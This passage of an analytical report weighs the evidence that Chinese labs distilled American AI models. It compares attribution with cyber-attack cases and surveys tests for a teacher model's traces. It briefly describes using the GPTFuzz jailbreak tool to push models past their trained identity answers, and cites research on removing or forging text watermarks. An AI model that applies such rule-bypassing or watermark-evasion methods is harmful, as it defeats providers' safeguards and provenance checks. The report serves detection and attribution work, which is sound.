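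The public evidence that the companies used distillation to train their main products is less complete. The strongest case may be MiniMax's. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and the timing matched the company's product plans. Anthropic could see the requests before the launch and the finished product afterwards, but not the training in between, which took place on MiniMax's computers.

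Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) summarises DeepSeek's fairly detailed account of how it trained R1. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, then used a small "cold-start" set of examples, some of them cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs, to begin a second round. The resulting model produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples from V3's post-training and fine-tuned V3's pre-trained base on the combined set.

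If this account is accurate, most of the examples in the final set came from DeepSeek's own model. Outputs from American models could still have been in the rest of the cold-start set, in V3's post-training data or in the text used for pre-training. Mahmood told Congress that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and added that the company had described using external data to improve it. But external data need not come from an American model, and even an admission that some of it did would not be enough to determine how much R1 depended on that data.

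### Converting exchanges into tokens

One way to judge whether the campaigns were big enough to matter is to compare their size with the amount of text used in post-training. In Interconnects, Lambert assumes each exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns combined. The table applies his assumption to each company, including Alibaba, whose campaign Anthropic disclosed later. The last column compares the results with Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's fine-tuning data.

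| Company | Claude exchanges | Tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 45–113 |

By the same two estimates, dividing the tokens extracted in the February campaigns equally among the three companies would give each 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times R1's whole fine-tuning set. That is about one order of magnitude, but CNAS uses the estimates to argue that the divided tokens would exceed the set "by orders of magnitude". The actual division was very unequal, with MiniMax's share 20 to 51 times the size of R1's set and DeepSeek's own share smaller than the set.

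Lambert thinks a fine-tuning set of 200 billion tokens, ten times the size of Olmo 3's, would be very reasonable. MiniMax's and Alibaba's exchanges could have supplied all or nearly all of a set that size. Moonshot's could have filled a set the size of Olmo 3's, but DeepSeek's would have filled less than a fifth of one.

Both sides of the comparison are rough. Epoch AI reached 6.4 billion tokens by multiplying R1's 800,000 examples by an assumed average of 8,000, about the length of R1-Zero's answers late in its training. Lambert also assumed a length for each exchange, and his figure could be far too high for some uses. When Claude grades an answer, it may need only a few hundred tokens. When it works as a coding agent, each request usually repeats much of the conversation so far, so a total token count would include the same text many times. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the February campaigns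 would total about 17 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's set.

Lambert concludes that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next major model. He suspects that a small team was experimenting without the knowledge of most of the training staff. His view is plausible if Anthropic found most of DeepSeek's requests, but he says it is hard to know how much the companies used Claude and other American models without being tracked. The agencies describe a DeepSeek campaign against four American providers, but nobody has published a total for it.

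A small amount of data can also have a large effect. When counted by examples instead of tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges equal almost a fifth of R1's fine-tuning set. Epoch AI took R1 as evidence that a limited number of reasoning traces can turn a pre-trained model into a competent reasoner. If DeepSeek used Claude to grade its own model's attempts, the number of tokens Claude wrote would be a poor measure of how much the grades helped.

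A company can also collect hundreds of billions of tokens and gain little from them, if it already has similar data or if the student model learns badly from that teacher model. Scale therefore measures only how much a company collected, though the agencies cite the campaigns' "sheer scale", along with their sophistication, as a sign that distillation is the core of these companies' development.

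The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of \$5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. The omission may be real, but the amount was probably not enormous. At the price Epoch AI lists for o1, \$60 per million output tokens, 6.4 billion tokens would have cost about \$384,000. Even if DeepSeek had bought five times as many and thrown most of them away, it would have paid about \$1.9 million. Nobody has published an estimate of the larger unknown, which is how much it would have cost DeepSeek to produce equally good data without a teacher.

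### What insiders have said

People who work in the industry might be able to fill gaps in the records. CNAS cites two from China as evidence that developers there see distillation as essential. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, urged the country's AI companies to stop relying on "shortcuts". CNAS says only that Wang "implied" they depend on distillation, and Wang's sentence does not mention it. Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, gave an interview in which, CNAS says, he "appeared" to confirm that the practice is widespread. ByteDance is not one of the six companies in the advisory.

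The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers in 2024 were more explicit. According to AsiaOne, they warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by more advanced companies. Their warning was about the possible effects of heavy reliance and doesn't establish how much the leading Chinese companies already relied on distillation.

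Chinese officials have taken similar positions in private and in public. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials complained about the collection of American models' outputs. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese officials may have known that Chinese companies distill American models, but they could also have defended a common technique without knowing what any particular company had done.

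The insiders who doubt that distillation was decisive have not published measurements either. The two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, but did not say how large. Lambert knows from Olmo 3 how much work it takes to make a teacher's outputs useful, and he would not call distillation crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training. But he has not seen their training data, and he accepts that the amounts taken by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model. He and the agencies disagree about the size of the effect, which neither has measured.

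## Lessons from the attribution of cyber attacks

People who investigate cyber attacks also have to name culprits using evidence that few others can see. They have had decades of practice, and later disclosures have confirmed some of their public accusations. Their experience is a good guide to who took the American models' outputs, but a much weaker guide to how much those outputs helped.

### From a clue to a name

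Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, points out that attributing a cyber attack can mean identifying the machine, the person using it or the party ultimately responsible. An investigator can be right about one and wrong about another. If Lambert is right that a small team at DeepSeek was using Claude without most of the training staff knowing, Anthropic could have identified the right employees without having discovered a company strategy.

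*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work of attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, technicians study log files and code to find out how the intruders got in. At the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other information and compare competing explanations of what the intruders were doing and what sort of group they were. At the strategic level, senior officials decide who was responsible, why they did it, and how to respond.

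In one example, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike noticed someone using the name "cpyy" in a series of coordinated break-ins. Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. The researcher then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder called "office" contained pictures of military hats and buildings. The researcher used these pictures to locate the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai.

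Attribution usually becomes less certain as investigators move from technical questions to political ones. Log files can show how someone entered a network, but they rarely show who gave the order. Investigators also use clues that an intruder can easily fake, such as working hours and the language settings on a computer. Governments have an advantage because they can draw on other sources. When hackers broke into the Pentagon and other American institutions in the late 1990s, investigators attributed the break-ins to the Russian government by combining the digital evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings.

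An intelligence agency might likewise learn what DeepSeek did with Claude's answers, which Anthropic's own records can't show.

In September 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued a guide to attributing cyber attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), investigators examine the attackers' techniques, their malicious software, the servers they used, their likely intent and reports from outside sources. They then state how confident they are. High confidence means they have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

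Companies use the same words differently. The security company Sophos defines high confidence partly by the quality and number of its sources, and its *Confidence assessment* warns that such a judgement might still be wrong. Anthropic's "high confidence" about the three labs could mean either thing.

### APT1, Sony and Olympic Destroyer

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit in Shanghai, Unit 61398, of stealing data from at least 141 organisations. Mandiant called the hackers APT1 and published over 3,000 technical details about them, including internet addresses and digital fingerprints of their software, which anyone who ran a network could search for. Mandiant also watched the hackers connect to their own attack servers 1,905 times. In more than 97% of those connections, they used Shanghai addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese.

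China's defence ministry replied that hackers often hijack other people's IP addresses. This was a fair objection to the evidence from addresses, but Mandiant had also traced individual hackers through the names they used online. In May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five members of the unit. Rid and Buchanan note that the prosecutors published less forensic detail than Mandiant had.

The hackers' reaction to the report was further evidence that Mandiant had found a real group's equipment. Their known activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until almost 160 days after the report. But the group would probably have paused even if Mandiant had been wrong about its employer. Two other hacking operations disappeared after the security company Kaspersky exposed them without naming a suspect or even a country.

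The question of who attacked Sony Pictures took much longer to settle in public. In November 2014 hackers wiped the company's computers and published its internal emails, shortly before it was due to release a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. It cited similarities to earlier North Korean software and attacks, and said it was withholding some evidence to protect sources and methods.

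Several security researchers were unconvinced that North Korea had hacked Sony. They noted that hackers reuse one another's code, and one company suspected a former Sony employee. In January 2015 the FBI's director said the hackers had sometimes failed to hide IP addresses used only by North Koreans, but he did not publish the records. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had had access to North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why officials were so confident but would not give their reasons. In September 2018 prosecutors finally published a long, detailed complaint against a North Korean programmer, which traced the email and social media accounts behind the attack.

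The sceptics had been reasonable, given what they had seen, but the FBI's conclusion held up. Withholding the evidence protected its sources but caused almost four years of avoidable doubt. It also makes it easy for other governments to dismiss an accusation as unproven. In C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018), a former American official recalls a Russian official defending North Korea at an international meeting by saying that Washington had not provided enough evidence.

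Even a perfect technical match can be misleading. In February 2018, malware later called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the website, Wi-Fi and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of a North Korean group, while some researchers saw links to Chinese hackers. Kaspersky found that it contained a hidden block of data identical to one in an earlier North Korean program. Microsoft's programming software uses this block to record the tools that built a program, but the block listed older tools than those used to build Olympic Destroyer. Someone had copied it in to mislead investigators. In 2020, American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

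The Cipher Brief argues that such tricks are meant to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. They may not be meant to fool intelligence services, which have sources other than the code.

### Judging the distillation claims

Anthropic used much the same kinds of evidence that the 2018 guide recommends, including infrastructure, behaviour, apparent purpose and confirmation from other companies. It would be hard to fake all of these. Framing MiniMax would have required sending 13 million requests to Claude, at considerable expense, and imitating MiniMax's product schedule. An honest mistake is a more realistic danger, especially where the requests came through resellers.

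The Congressional Research Service ranks public accusations by who makes them. It puts statements by the US government first, then research by outside security companies, then unnamed officials quoted in the news. It puts claims by victims last, as "conjecture", because victims rarely provide evidence. The September advisory would rank near the top and Anthropic's claims near the bottom, but the ranking is a poor guide to how well outsiders can check either. Anthropic explained how it identified the accounts, whereas the agencies did not show how they knew which outputs had trained which Chinese models.

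Outsiders could spot the inconsistent dates in the advisory's DeepSeek entry only because the agencies had named particular models. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an attribution more credible and improves it, since others can correct and add to it.

Mandiant's readers could search their own networks, but an ordinary reader has no Claude traffic to examine. Only other AI developers and cloud providers could make a similar check. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes how American developers have come to use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded to promote AI safety, to detect distillation together. This gives them more data for checking claims, but they compete with the companies accused.

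The Fudan commentary also argues that Washington has used the issue to bring its AI companies and policies into line. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits accusing them of training on copyrighted work without permission. Those lawsuits have little bearing on whether the companies' own complaint is true, though they matter to whether it is fair. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

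Commercial interests are normal in this field. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a paper on how analysts describe hackers, notes that private investigators' accounts vary with what they can see, their position and their incentives. Mandiant sold security services and benefited from the publicity around APT1, but its accusation was well founded. An accuser's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but we can't infer from it what the evidence would show.

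Governments have no agreed standard for how much evidence to publish when they attribute a cyber attack. When NATO blamed China for a hacking campaign called Hafnium, the Chinese foreign ministry objected that the published technical details were not "a complete chain of evidence" (Kuehn, 2023). *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official accusations mention evidence or indicate how probable the conclusion is. The distillation advisory is therefore not unusually secretive.

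The agencies could still say more without exposing a source. Jim Richberg, then the US intelligence community's manager for cyber issues, told C4ISRNET that officials could reveal that they had seen something about an attacker's infrastructure, because they could have seen it in many ways. Similarly, the agencies could say whether they based their claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs on people, documents or a comparison of the two models. Readers would then have some idea how direct the evidence was.

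Mistakes would also have practical consequences. The agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

The agencies were most careful in their claims about the Chinese government. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it was "likely" aware of the campaigns. US intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%, so if the agencies followed them, they left a 20 to 45% chance that Beijing did not know. CyberScoop goes further than the advisory's summary, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by China's leaders. Awareness does not imply encouragement, and the agencies did not rule out direction merely by not claiming it.

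In their summary, they call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy without any such qualification. Yet that claim is also an inference, and it matters more for estimating how much the companies gained.

### From naming the culprit to measuring the gain

The damage from the Sony attack was obvious, and the hard part was working out who had caused it. Distillation presents the opposite problem, because there is good evidence of who took the outputs but little evidence of how much the outputs helped. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that companies which distill American models on an industrial scale see "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training, but their summary does not quantify either gain.

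A closer precedent is estimating what stolen trade secrets cost. Rid and Buchanan classify damage from cyber attacks as direct or indirect, and as immediate or delayed. A wiped computer is direct and immediate damage. If a competitor uses stolen designs to win customers years later, the damage is indirect and delayed, which makes it the hardest kind to measure. They give the controversial example of Nortel, a Canadian network equipment maker that hackers spied on before it collapsed.

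The best-known American estimate of losses from intellectual property theft comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. In 2017 it put the annual cost of counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets to the US economy at between \$225 billion and \$600 billion. It assumed that a fifth of counterfeit sales replaced legitimate ones. This is a guess about what buyers would otherwise have done, similar to guessing what a lab would have done without a teacher model to distill from.

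Trade secrets made up \$180 billion to \$540 billion of the total, or 80% of the low figure and 90% of the high one. Most victims never report thefts and many never find out about them, so instead of adding up thefts, the commission relied on a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, a group that promotes the protection of intellectual property. They had looked at estimates for other illicit activity, such as tax evasion and corruption, and judged that trade secret theft probably cost 1 to 3% of national income. The commission applied those percentages to a US economy then worth about \$18 trillion a year. If the right share were 0.5%, the cost would be \$90 billion, and the method gives no way to tell which share is correct.

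The commission had acknowledged in 2013 that the exact figure was unknowable. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined earlier estimates of losses from counterfeiting and piracy. It found that three widely quoted government figures could not be traced to any underlying study, and that results in this field depend heavily on assumptions. In a 2013 study, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, took car accidents and employee theft as its comparisons instead, and suggested that cyber crime and espionage together cost the United States around \$100 billion a year.

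Even a perfect estimate of the victim's loss would not measure the thief's gain. A company whose designs are stolen still has them, and the thief may lack the skill or equipment to use them. With distillation, the two amounts could differ widely. MiniMax might have gained several months of progress from Claude's answers while Anthropic lost hardly any customers, or it might have gained little and still drawn customers away by charging less. The billions of dollars Anthropic spent developing Claude do not measure MiniMax's gain either.

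American courts sometimes measure the gain more directly, by estimating the head start that stolen secrets gave a competitor. In 1965 a federal appeals court approved a two-year ban on a company that had used secrets from 3M to build a precision tape recorder. The ban lasted roughly as long as an honest competitor would have needed to develop such a machine once the secrets were public. This head start is the same kind of quantity as the counterfactual contribution of distillation. To estimate the head start, judges can order companies to hand over documents and can question their engineers under oath.

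*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures what East Germany's economy gained from spying. It uses records of the information that the country's foreign intelligence service received from informants over about two decades, and compares the flow of information relevant to each industry with later changes in that industry's productivity gap with West Germany. Industries that received more information closed more of the gap, and a relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit. If distillation works similarly, the number of exchanges could be a poor guide to what a lab gained. The paper also finds signs that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research. The study was possible only because the intelligence service's records became available after the state collapsed.

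## Tests that look for a teacher's traces in a student model

A model trained on Claude's answers may still write a little like Claude. Outsiders can look for such traces without seeing the training files, so these tests can provide evidence about whether a company used Claude's outputs to train a particular model, which account records leave open. The better tests require the probability that the model assigns to each token, and outsiders can compute this for many of the strongest Chinese models because their weights are open.

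### Models that give the wrong name

Some models introduce themselves as a competitor's product. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026), an opinion column, describes Moonshot's Kimi introducing itself to a user as Claude. This is weak evidence of distillation because Moonshot lets customers run programs written for Claude on Kimi by changing one setting, and such a program could include instructions that identify the model as Claude.

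Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, scored how often a model misidentifies itself. They began with 50 prompts, which included questions such as which company developed the model, along with translations of those questions. GPTFuzz, a program designed to get models to break their rules, then rewrote the prompts repeatedly to get past the answer the developer had trained the model to give. GPT-4o mini checked each reply against the known facts. The strict version of the score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model or to come from another company.

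Among the 2024 models Lee and colleagues tested, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 each had a strict score of 25%. In 32% of Qwen-Max's cases, the wrong name was Claude, and the model often announced that it would not play a role before giving that name. But some of the prompts may have suggested the answer. DeepSeek-V3's score fell to 7% when Lee and colleagues counted only replies to prompts without names or other identity words.

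The test also gave odd results for American models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, tested before post-training, scored 28.8%, higher than DeepSeek-V3. It probably learned the names from chatbot text on the web. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT outputs, but the model's answers mostly attributed it to Microsoft or to a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI, and the test counted neither answer as an error.

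Post-training can almost eliminate the wrong names. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the rate of wrong names was 20.8% before post-training and 0.1% after. A developer can therefore correct the name while keeping everything else the model learned from its teacher, so a model that names itself correctly may still have learned from Claude.

### Similar answers

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely models' answers resemble GPT-4o's. They gave each model questions from three public collections, covering general reasoning, mathematics and ordinary chatbot requests. A language model compared the answers with GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, and rated the similarity from 1 to 5.

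The ratings were close together. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest, 3.63. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 3.74, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, while an earlier version of GPT-4o itself had only 4.24. As a check, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on the reference answers and tested it on the same questions. Its rating on one collection rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. Imitation clearly raises the rating, but other things might too.

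The paper's results for reasoning models suggest that its similarity ratings don't reliably identify a model's teacher. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 70B on R1's outputs, so R1 is certainly its teacher. Yet on the mathematics questions, this model was rated 3.78 for similarity to R1 and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, so the ratings barely distinguished the teacher from another strong model. R1 itself was rated 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, higher than the 4.50 for OpenAI's own finished o1, although R1 is unlikely to be a closer copy of o1-preview than o1 is.

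### Whether a model has seen a question

A narrower test checks whether a model trained on a particular piece of data. Researchers call this membership inference and usually do it by measuring how well the model predicts the text. With distillation, the investigator may know which question the company sent to the teacher but not the exact reasoning the student learned from.

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, get around this by examining the student's own answer. They noticed that a model answering a question from its training set is almost certain of most of the tokens it writes, while a new question makes it hesitate more often. Their score uses the probabilities $p_i$ of the first 300 tokens:

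$$S = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{300}(1-p_i)^{0.6}$$

$E$ is the number of those tokens with a probability below 1. A token with a probability of 99% adds about 0.06 to the sum, and one with a probability of 60% adds about 0.58. A low score therefore suggests that the model was trained on the question.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the test rates a random question the model trained on as more suspicious than a random one it did not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on S1, a public set of reasoning problems, the new score had an AUC of 0.855, while older methods ranged from 0.44 to 0.55.

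The result depended heavily on the data. Across three sizes of Qwen and three training sets, Zhang and colleagues got AUCs from 0.562, barely better than chance, to 0.918. In the best case, the test identified 47% of the questions used in training while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

An American provider could combine this test with its account records. If Anthropic ran the test on the questions that MiniMax's accounts had sent to Claude and found signs that MiniMax had trained its open model on them, it would have evidence connecting the requests to the model. But the test doesn't show where the answers came from. MiniMax could have trained on the same questions with answers from its own model, or both companies could have taken the questions from a public collection.

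### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, try to identify the teacher. They collect answers to the same questions from several candidate teachers and measure how well the suspected student predicts each teacher's answers. Simply choosing the teacher whose answers the student predicts best works badly, because some teachers write text that every model predicts well.

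The researchers therefore compare the student with an earlier model from the same family, called the reference. If $\ell$ is the average surprise per token, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next, a teacher's score is

$$f = \ell_{\text{reference}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that surprisal on Claude's text is 1.0 for the reference model and 0.7 for the student, while on Llama's text it is 0.5 for the reference and 0.4 for the student. The student still predicts Llama's text better, but it has improved more over the reference on Claude's text, so the method selects Claude as the teacher.

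To test this, Rawat and colleagues trained small models on answers from one of three teachers and kept the 19 that improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from R1. When the researchers gave it only R1's final answers, without the reasoning traces, it got none of the seven right. American developers often hide their models' traces, so outsiders lack the text they would most need for this test. But Anthropic and OpenAI have their own models' full traces and could run the test on any open Chinese model.

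Choosing the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the real one is on it. To decide whether it was, the researchers required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin. This version detected 13 of the 19 students. It detected all 12 whose teachers wrote out their reasoning, but only one of the seven that had learned from Meta's Llama 3.3, which does not write out its reasoning.

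They then removed the true teacher from the list, so that any match would be wrong. The test made no false matches when they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher. When they had set it without any of that teacher's students, the test produced false matches for 5 of the 19. Someone testing for distillation from a newly released Claude model would therefore first need to train some students on it to set the margin. Every model in this experiment had a teacher, so the false alarm rate for models without one could differ.

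Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three disputed or puzzling cases. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the most likely teacher was another Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, which came out between QwQ's preview and final release. For R1, o1 and the QwQ preview were near the top of the list. For OpenAI's own gpt-oss models, the top candidates were R1 and the QwQ preview. The researchers had no suitable earlier OpenAI model for comparison and used the much older GPT-2 XL instead, so they consider this last result highly uncertain.

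They found another possible trace of o1 in its unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set. They made a copy of o1's answers with plain codes in place of these characters, then measured the student's preference for the original over the copy, after allowing for the reference model's preference. This adjusted preference was 0.057 to 0.073 for four models they had trained on o1's outputs, at most 0.037 for nine American models with no known connection to o1, and 0.937 for R1.

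This supports OpenAI's old accusation that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs, though Rawat and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and one of them works at OpenAI. The reference for R1 was also a much smaller and older DeepSeek model, so the gap could reflect other changes DeepSeek made between the two. The choice of reference can change the gap a lot. The larger gpt-oss model had a gap of 0.32 compared with the smaller gpt-oss model and 0.83 compared with GPT-2 XL. We therefore can't conclude from R1's large gap that it learned more from o1 than the four test models did.

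### Shadow models

In *Poster*, a short preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) estimate how often a model that didn't learn from a suspected teacher would look as if it had. They train "shadow models", which are stand-ins whose history they know, fifty on the suspected teacher's reasoning and fifty on reference answers to the same questions. All the shadow models start from the same base model and are otherwise trained the same way, so any consistent difference between the two groups comes from the material they learned from.

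The investigator then measures how well each shadow predicts the teacher's reasoning. For every question, this gives one range of results for models that learned from the teacher and another for those that did not. The suspect's result on that question will fit one range a little better than the other. The test adds up this evidence over 500 questions to get a total score $\Lambda$, and compares it with the totals of the $M$ innocent shadows:

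$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of innocent shadows with } \Lambda \geq \Lambda_{\text{suspect}}}{M+1}$$

The result is a p-value, an estimate of how often an innocent model would score at least as high as the suspect. If none of the 50 innocent shadows scores that high, $p$ is 1/51, or just under 0.02, which is the lowest value 50 shadows can give. To reach 0.001, the investigator would need 999 innocent shadows.

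With Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the base for the suspect models, the test flagged every suspect distilled from the teacher and no others, at a significance level of 0.02. The AUC was only 0.64 to 0.67 on a single question but reached 1 over all 500, because the weak evidence from each question adds up. The test still worked, though less clearly, when the suspect was trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning.

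The conditions of Chen and Du's test would be hard to reproduce for a Chinese lab's model. The test assumes that the investigator has questions the suspect model trained on and knows how its developer trained it. Testing a model like Kimi K3 the same way would also require fine-tuning dozens of models of similar size. Chen and Du's innocent shadow models learned only from reference answers, but a Chinese lab's innocent model would more likely have learned from reasoning written by the lab's own models or another company's. It might therefore resemble Claude more than the innocent shadow models resembled their teacher, and a test calibrated on such shadow models could wrongly flag it.

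### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can also deliberately put a trace into its model's text. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* explains a simple watermark in which a secret key marks some of the possible next tokens as a "green list" and the model slightly favours them. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

A student that trains on this text may learn the same preferences. Researchers call the watermark "radioactive" when it leaves a detectable trace in the student's own writing. Suppose the green list always contains half the likely tokens, the teacher picks from it 70% of the time, and the student does so 52% of the time after training. That 52% is unremarkable in a 200-token answer, but in 10,000 tokens it is four standard deviations above the expected half, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000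 tries. An investigator can get that much text by asking the student more questions.

This would be stronger evidence than a similar style, because an independent lab has no reason to favour words chosen by Anthropic's secret key. Its model could still pick up the preference from Claude's text on the web, though. Rawat and colleagues also cite research showing that watermarks often weaken or disappear during later training. According to United Nations University, researchers at ETH Zurich found how to remove or forge such watermarks by querying a watermarked model, succeeding more than 80% of the time for under \$50.

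On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration was finding "watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese models, according to MeriTalk. In the remarks quoted in Reuters' *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*, he did not name any models or explain how anyone had found the marks. The next day, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, Axios reported. The Treasury does not seem to have published any test results since.

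Bessent is unlikely to have meant a text watermark from Claude, since Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) that future Claude models would carry one. That watermark uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, in which a key and the preceding few words determine how the model chooses among suitable words. Google had already tried that method on some of Gemini's traffic, so Bessent could have meant Gemini. He may also have used "watermarks" loosely, for wrong names or similar phrasing.

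Watermarks should be more useful in future cases. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists marks on models as old as Claude Opus 3, and some regulators and independent researchers can now use the company's detector. But outputs that Chinese companies collected before Anthropic added the marks don't contain them. Code contains few marks because there is often little choice about the next token, and coding was one of the main subjects of Moonshot's and MiniMax's requests. A teacher's grades contain hardly any text that could carry a mark.

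### How many accusations would be right

Even a test that catches most models that learned from Claude will often lead people to accuse the wrong companies if its false alarm rate is high. Suppose 10 of 50 models learned from Claude, and a test catches 9 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 40, then 9 of the 11 flagged models learned from Claude. If it flags 30% of the other 40, that adds 12 false alarms, and only 9 of the 21 flagged models learned from Claude.

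Both rates are realistic. Rawat and colleagues' test named a wrong teacher for 26% of the students when the true teacher was new to the test. The example also shows why a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that a flagged model is 95% likely to have been distilled. With a 5% false alarm rate, 2 of the 11 flagged models, or 18%, had not been distilled.

Other evidence changes these odds. Suppose the investigator tests 50 models, all from companies that account records already connect to Claude, and 40 of the models did learn from it. Even with a false alarm rate of 30%, the test would make 36 correct accusations and 3 false ones. But most of that reliability comes from the account records, because someone who accused all 50 without testing any would be right 80% of the time.

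### Detecting a trace and measuring its effect

A positive result could mean the teacher contributed a great deal or almost nothing. Rawat and colleagues repeated their test while a small Qwen model was learning from each of three teachers. After 32 examples, they could already identify the right teacher every time. That is 0.004% of the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set.

A stronger trace also did not mean a larger benefit to the student. Their detection test flagged a student that had gained 4.2 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems, but missed another that had gained at least 6. Similarity ratings have the same problem. Among the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, Lee and colleagues rated the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen version 3.25 for similarity to R1 and the 32-billion-parameter version 3.77, so the rating depends partly on the student's size.

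None of these tests measures how much capability a student gained from its teacher. Chen and Du deliberately trained their suspect models to perform about as well as the base model they started from, so the distilled ones had gained little or no ability from the teacher. The test still flagged all of the distilled models.

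## Why models resemble each other without direct copying

Two models can write alike, make the same mistakes and even call themselves by the same wrong name when neither developer has queried the other's model. The more often this happens, the weaker resemblance is as evidence of distillation.

### Shared data and methods

Most developers begin training their models on much the same text. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), early versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Google's PaLM all used scraped collections such as Common Crawl (a free archive of the public web), GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange.

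In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families. They read each developer's technical report, then the documentation of the datasets and models it named, and continued backwards in this way for up to nine steps. The same sources appeared repeatedly, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia, open collections of mathematics problems, and text generated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Every family except Mistral 7B depended on a closed model somewhere in its ancestry. In some of these links, the closed model only graded a test, so we can't conclude that 14 of the 15 families trained on closed models' text.

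Developers also use similar methods. Almost all of them train the same basic kind of network to predict the next token. If two labs then use RLVR on the same competition problems, they reward the same correct answers, and both models will tend towards reasoning that produces them. Influence can also run from Chinese labs to American ones. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025) that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models might have been influenced by R1. An American reasoning model could therefore resemble R1 because its developers read DeepSeek's paper.

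### Making the same mistakes

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their mistakes are more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong.

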